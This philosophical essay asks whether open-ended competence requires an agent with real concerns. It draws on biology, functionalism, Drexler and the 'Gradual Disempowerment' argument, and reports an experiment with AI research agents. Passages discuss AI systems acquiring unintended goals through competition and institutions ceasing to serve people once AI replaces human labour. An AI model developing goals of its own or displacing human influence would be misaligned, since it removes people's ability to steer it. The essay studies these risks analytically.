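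The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo refined this account in 2005. An organism is either alive or dead, so staying alive does not by itself explain how its situation can get better or worse while it is in no immediate danger. Di Paolo added that the organism must be able to register that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and to act on this. The usual example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar before it starves, and on this view the sugar is food only because the bacterium needs it.

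John Haugeland, another philosopher, thought that more than being alive was required. In a 1979 essay on how people understand language, he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". To follow a story, a reader has to see why a character is ashamed or what she is risking. Haugeland held that only a being that cares who it is, as a lasting whole, can care about such things, and that only such a being can read.

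Assigned values would not satisfy any of them. An instruction to pay up to nine euros a kilo for hake does not cover fish that smells of diesel, and whoever adds a rule about diesel will have forgotten something else. The restaurant owner does not need the rule, because she wants her restaurant to survive and can see that bad fish threatens it. She would also notice if her instructions were wrong. In the drought market, the hospital's program kept bidding according to the van owner's card, but a nurse holding that card would have complained.

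Di Paolo's condition would require Baum's programs to monitor their balances and try to protect them. None of them does either, even though the system deletes those that run out of money. A language model told to watch its balance and avoid bankruptcy would come closer to meeting the condition. Jonas could still object that the money is only a number in a record, whereas an animal is made of what it gains and loses.

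### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define states of mind by what they do, regardless of what they are made of or where they came from. For them, what matters about a weight is the choices it leads to. Suppose the restaurant owner scores each box of fish by multiplying its freshness by three and subtracting its price. Software that applies her formula to the same facts will choose the same box every time, even though she cares about the choice and the software does not.

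The reply is correct for a fixed formula, but the owner's formula changes. If a party of forty cancels, a kilo of hake that was worth nine euros to her may be worth only two. Software that still has the old limit and pays seven euros loses five on every kilo. The programmer can fix this by connecting the software to the bookings, but somebody will still have to anticipate other changes, such as a broken freezer. Project Deal's duplicate snowboard was an error of the same kind. The owner's concern supplies the formula and also leads her to correct it when her situation changes.

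A functionalist can answer that the software needs more information and background knowledge, neither of which requires a stake. Language models have made this answer much stronger. A model trained on text about fish, fuel and food poisoning can work out, without being given a rule, that fish smelling of diesel is a bad purchase. It would have found the relevant fact even if, as Haugeland would have said, it did not really understand.

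People can also predict a system's behaviour from goals without deciding whether it cares about anything. According to the blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* holds that AI has no wants of its own, but that people can reason about it as though it did. Experiments are then needed to find out whether a machine without needs can keep its standards up to date in situations nobody foresaw, and Jonas's distinction between having and serving a purpose cannot settle this in advance.

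### Natural selection

Natural selection is the hardest case for the view that competence must begin with a concern. Suppose one bacterium in a thousand carries a variant that leaves 1 percent more descendants in each generation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1 percent per generation, so carriers make up half of the population after about 700 generations. Nobody chose this advantage or wanted the variant to spread. Over billions of years, this process has produced eyes, immune systems and human beings, who have more open-ended competence than anything else it has produced.

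Jonas could reply that the organisms that took part in evolution all had something to lose, since on his view even a bacterium has concerns. Evolution would then resemble a market, where every participant has a stake although the whole has no goal.

Selection can operate without such participants. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA from a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube. The versions that the enzyme copied fastest took over. After 74 transfers, the molecules had lost about five sixths of their length. They had no metabolism to maintain, so Jonas would not say that anything mattered to them. But they also lost the ability to infect bacteria and became good only at being copied quickly. The experiment shows that selection needs no concerns, but not that it can produce open-ended competence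 without them. All the creatures that have this competence descend from a long line of organisms with needs, and nobody can rerun their history without the needs to see whether the competence would still arise.

Selection also produced organisms and their concerns. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that selection favours reproduction, not welfare, yet pain helps animals avoid injury and the pleasure of eating keeps them nourished. So a process without concerns produced beings that have them. This weakens the objection to assigned values, because an animal's hunger also has an origin outside the animal. But it may matter that selection gave animals hunger and pain as well as fixed responses, because a lasting need gives an animal a way to judge situations that none of its ancestors met.

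Even in bacteria, the ability to find something can be separate from the need for it. The biologist Julius Adler reported in 1969 that bacteria sensed and swam towards some sugars they could not use. Some bacteria also steer by their own energy level, which fits Di Paolo's account better.

Drexler sets out how evolved systems differ from engineered ones.

| | Evolved systems | Engineered systems |
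|---|---|---|
| Source of new abilities | Gradual evolution | Research and development |
| Abilities required | General life skills | Performance of specific tasks |
| Measure of success | Reproduction | Fitness for purpose |
| Continuous existence | Necessary | Optional |
| Acting on goals in the wider world | Necessary | Optional |

Drexler compares engineered systems with evolved ones to show that AI need not have an animal's drives. But engineered systems depend more on concerns outside them, because they are fit for a purpose only if somebody has that purpose, while evolution doesn't require anyone to have one. The comparison also associates general life skills with the systems that need goals.

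Drexler also sees a danger that evolutionary pressure, which turned simple creatures into capable agents, could produce agents that nobody intended among AI services. If engineers build a system from parts without goals and keep whichever parts survive competition, as Baum did, they cannot assume that the parts will remain without goals.

### AI agents on open research questions

A recent experiment with AI agents provides a little evidence on whether assigned values are enough for open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000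 for using the model, plus computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the results.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help on the research itself. The researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own, yet they gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Neither agent spent half its money. The first had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it chose one after five hours. The other tried several signals that failed and concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

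The agents had automatic reviewers, which found many of the faults that the researchers later criticised. One serious fault was that the data came from small, hand-picked or artificial examples, but the reviews listed it among many minor complaints. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. In this respect they failed to judge relevance, since they had the facts that mattered most but gave them about the same weight as the rest.

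Haugeland might have expected this from researchers with nothing at stake. A graduate student whose career depended on the paper would probably have used the remaining money, and might have been uneasy enough about the artificial data to start again. But Kirgis and colleagues suggest other causes. The agents lost track of instructions during long runs, misjudged how much they could do in an hour, and had to produce a paper even if they would have done better to give up. Members of the team disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgement, or became stuck on early conclusions. Earlier trial runs with the model's extended reasoning switched off produced much worse writing and literature reviews, so extended reasoning reduced some of the weakness without giving the agents a stake in the work.

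It may also have helped that the agents had nothing at stake. They had no careers to protect, unlike the scientists in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, who were under pressure to publish positive results. Seven of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would select flattering results. Instead, the agents reported negative findings and dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted those claims.

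The evidence is limited to two papers and five runs, including the trial runs and a repeat of one question using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That model made many of the same mistakes, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some leading members of the team doubt that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. No human researchers worked under the same limits with nothing at stake, so the experiment cannot show whether the mistakes came from a lack of concern or a lack of skill.

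### Why institutions serve people

Even if assigned weights work as well as a participant's own concerns, it may matter who holds the concerns. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these systems need people to function. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also because the systems depend on human work and thought.

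People can buy coffee because they have money, and most have money because their work is useful to somebody. Kulveit and colleagues point out that payments for labour have made up around 60 percent of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent of it. If machines did the work more cheaply, less of the money would go to workers, and the economy would respond less to what they want. People who have only their labour to sell, however much they wanted coffee, could end up like trader A once B had almost lost interest in A's good.

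States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines for administration would have less reason to respond to its citizens. Making each machine follow its designer's intentions would not solve this problem, because the system as a whole could still serve fewer and fewer people.

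The argument explains some of the link between institutions and human concerns, but probably not all of it. Many societies support people who will never work again, though they often have votes, savings, and relatives who do work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep an income by owning capital or through redistribution, and could remain well off while losing influence. States funded by oil are a rough comparison, because they need less from their taxpayers. Several are autocracies, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. If Norway is a guide, people who are still needed can build institutions that last after the need weakens.

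Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns what participants can do when an institution stops serving them. Workers can strike, customers can leave, and soldiers can refuse to fire, and they do so because their own situation has become worse. A program that bids for a household has the household's preferences only as long as somebody maintains them. If its owner replaced them with a company's, it would bid just as competently for the company and would have no reason to object.
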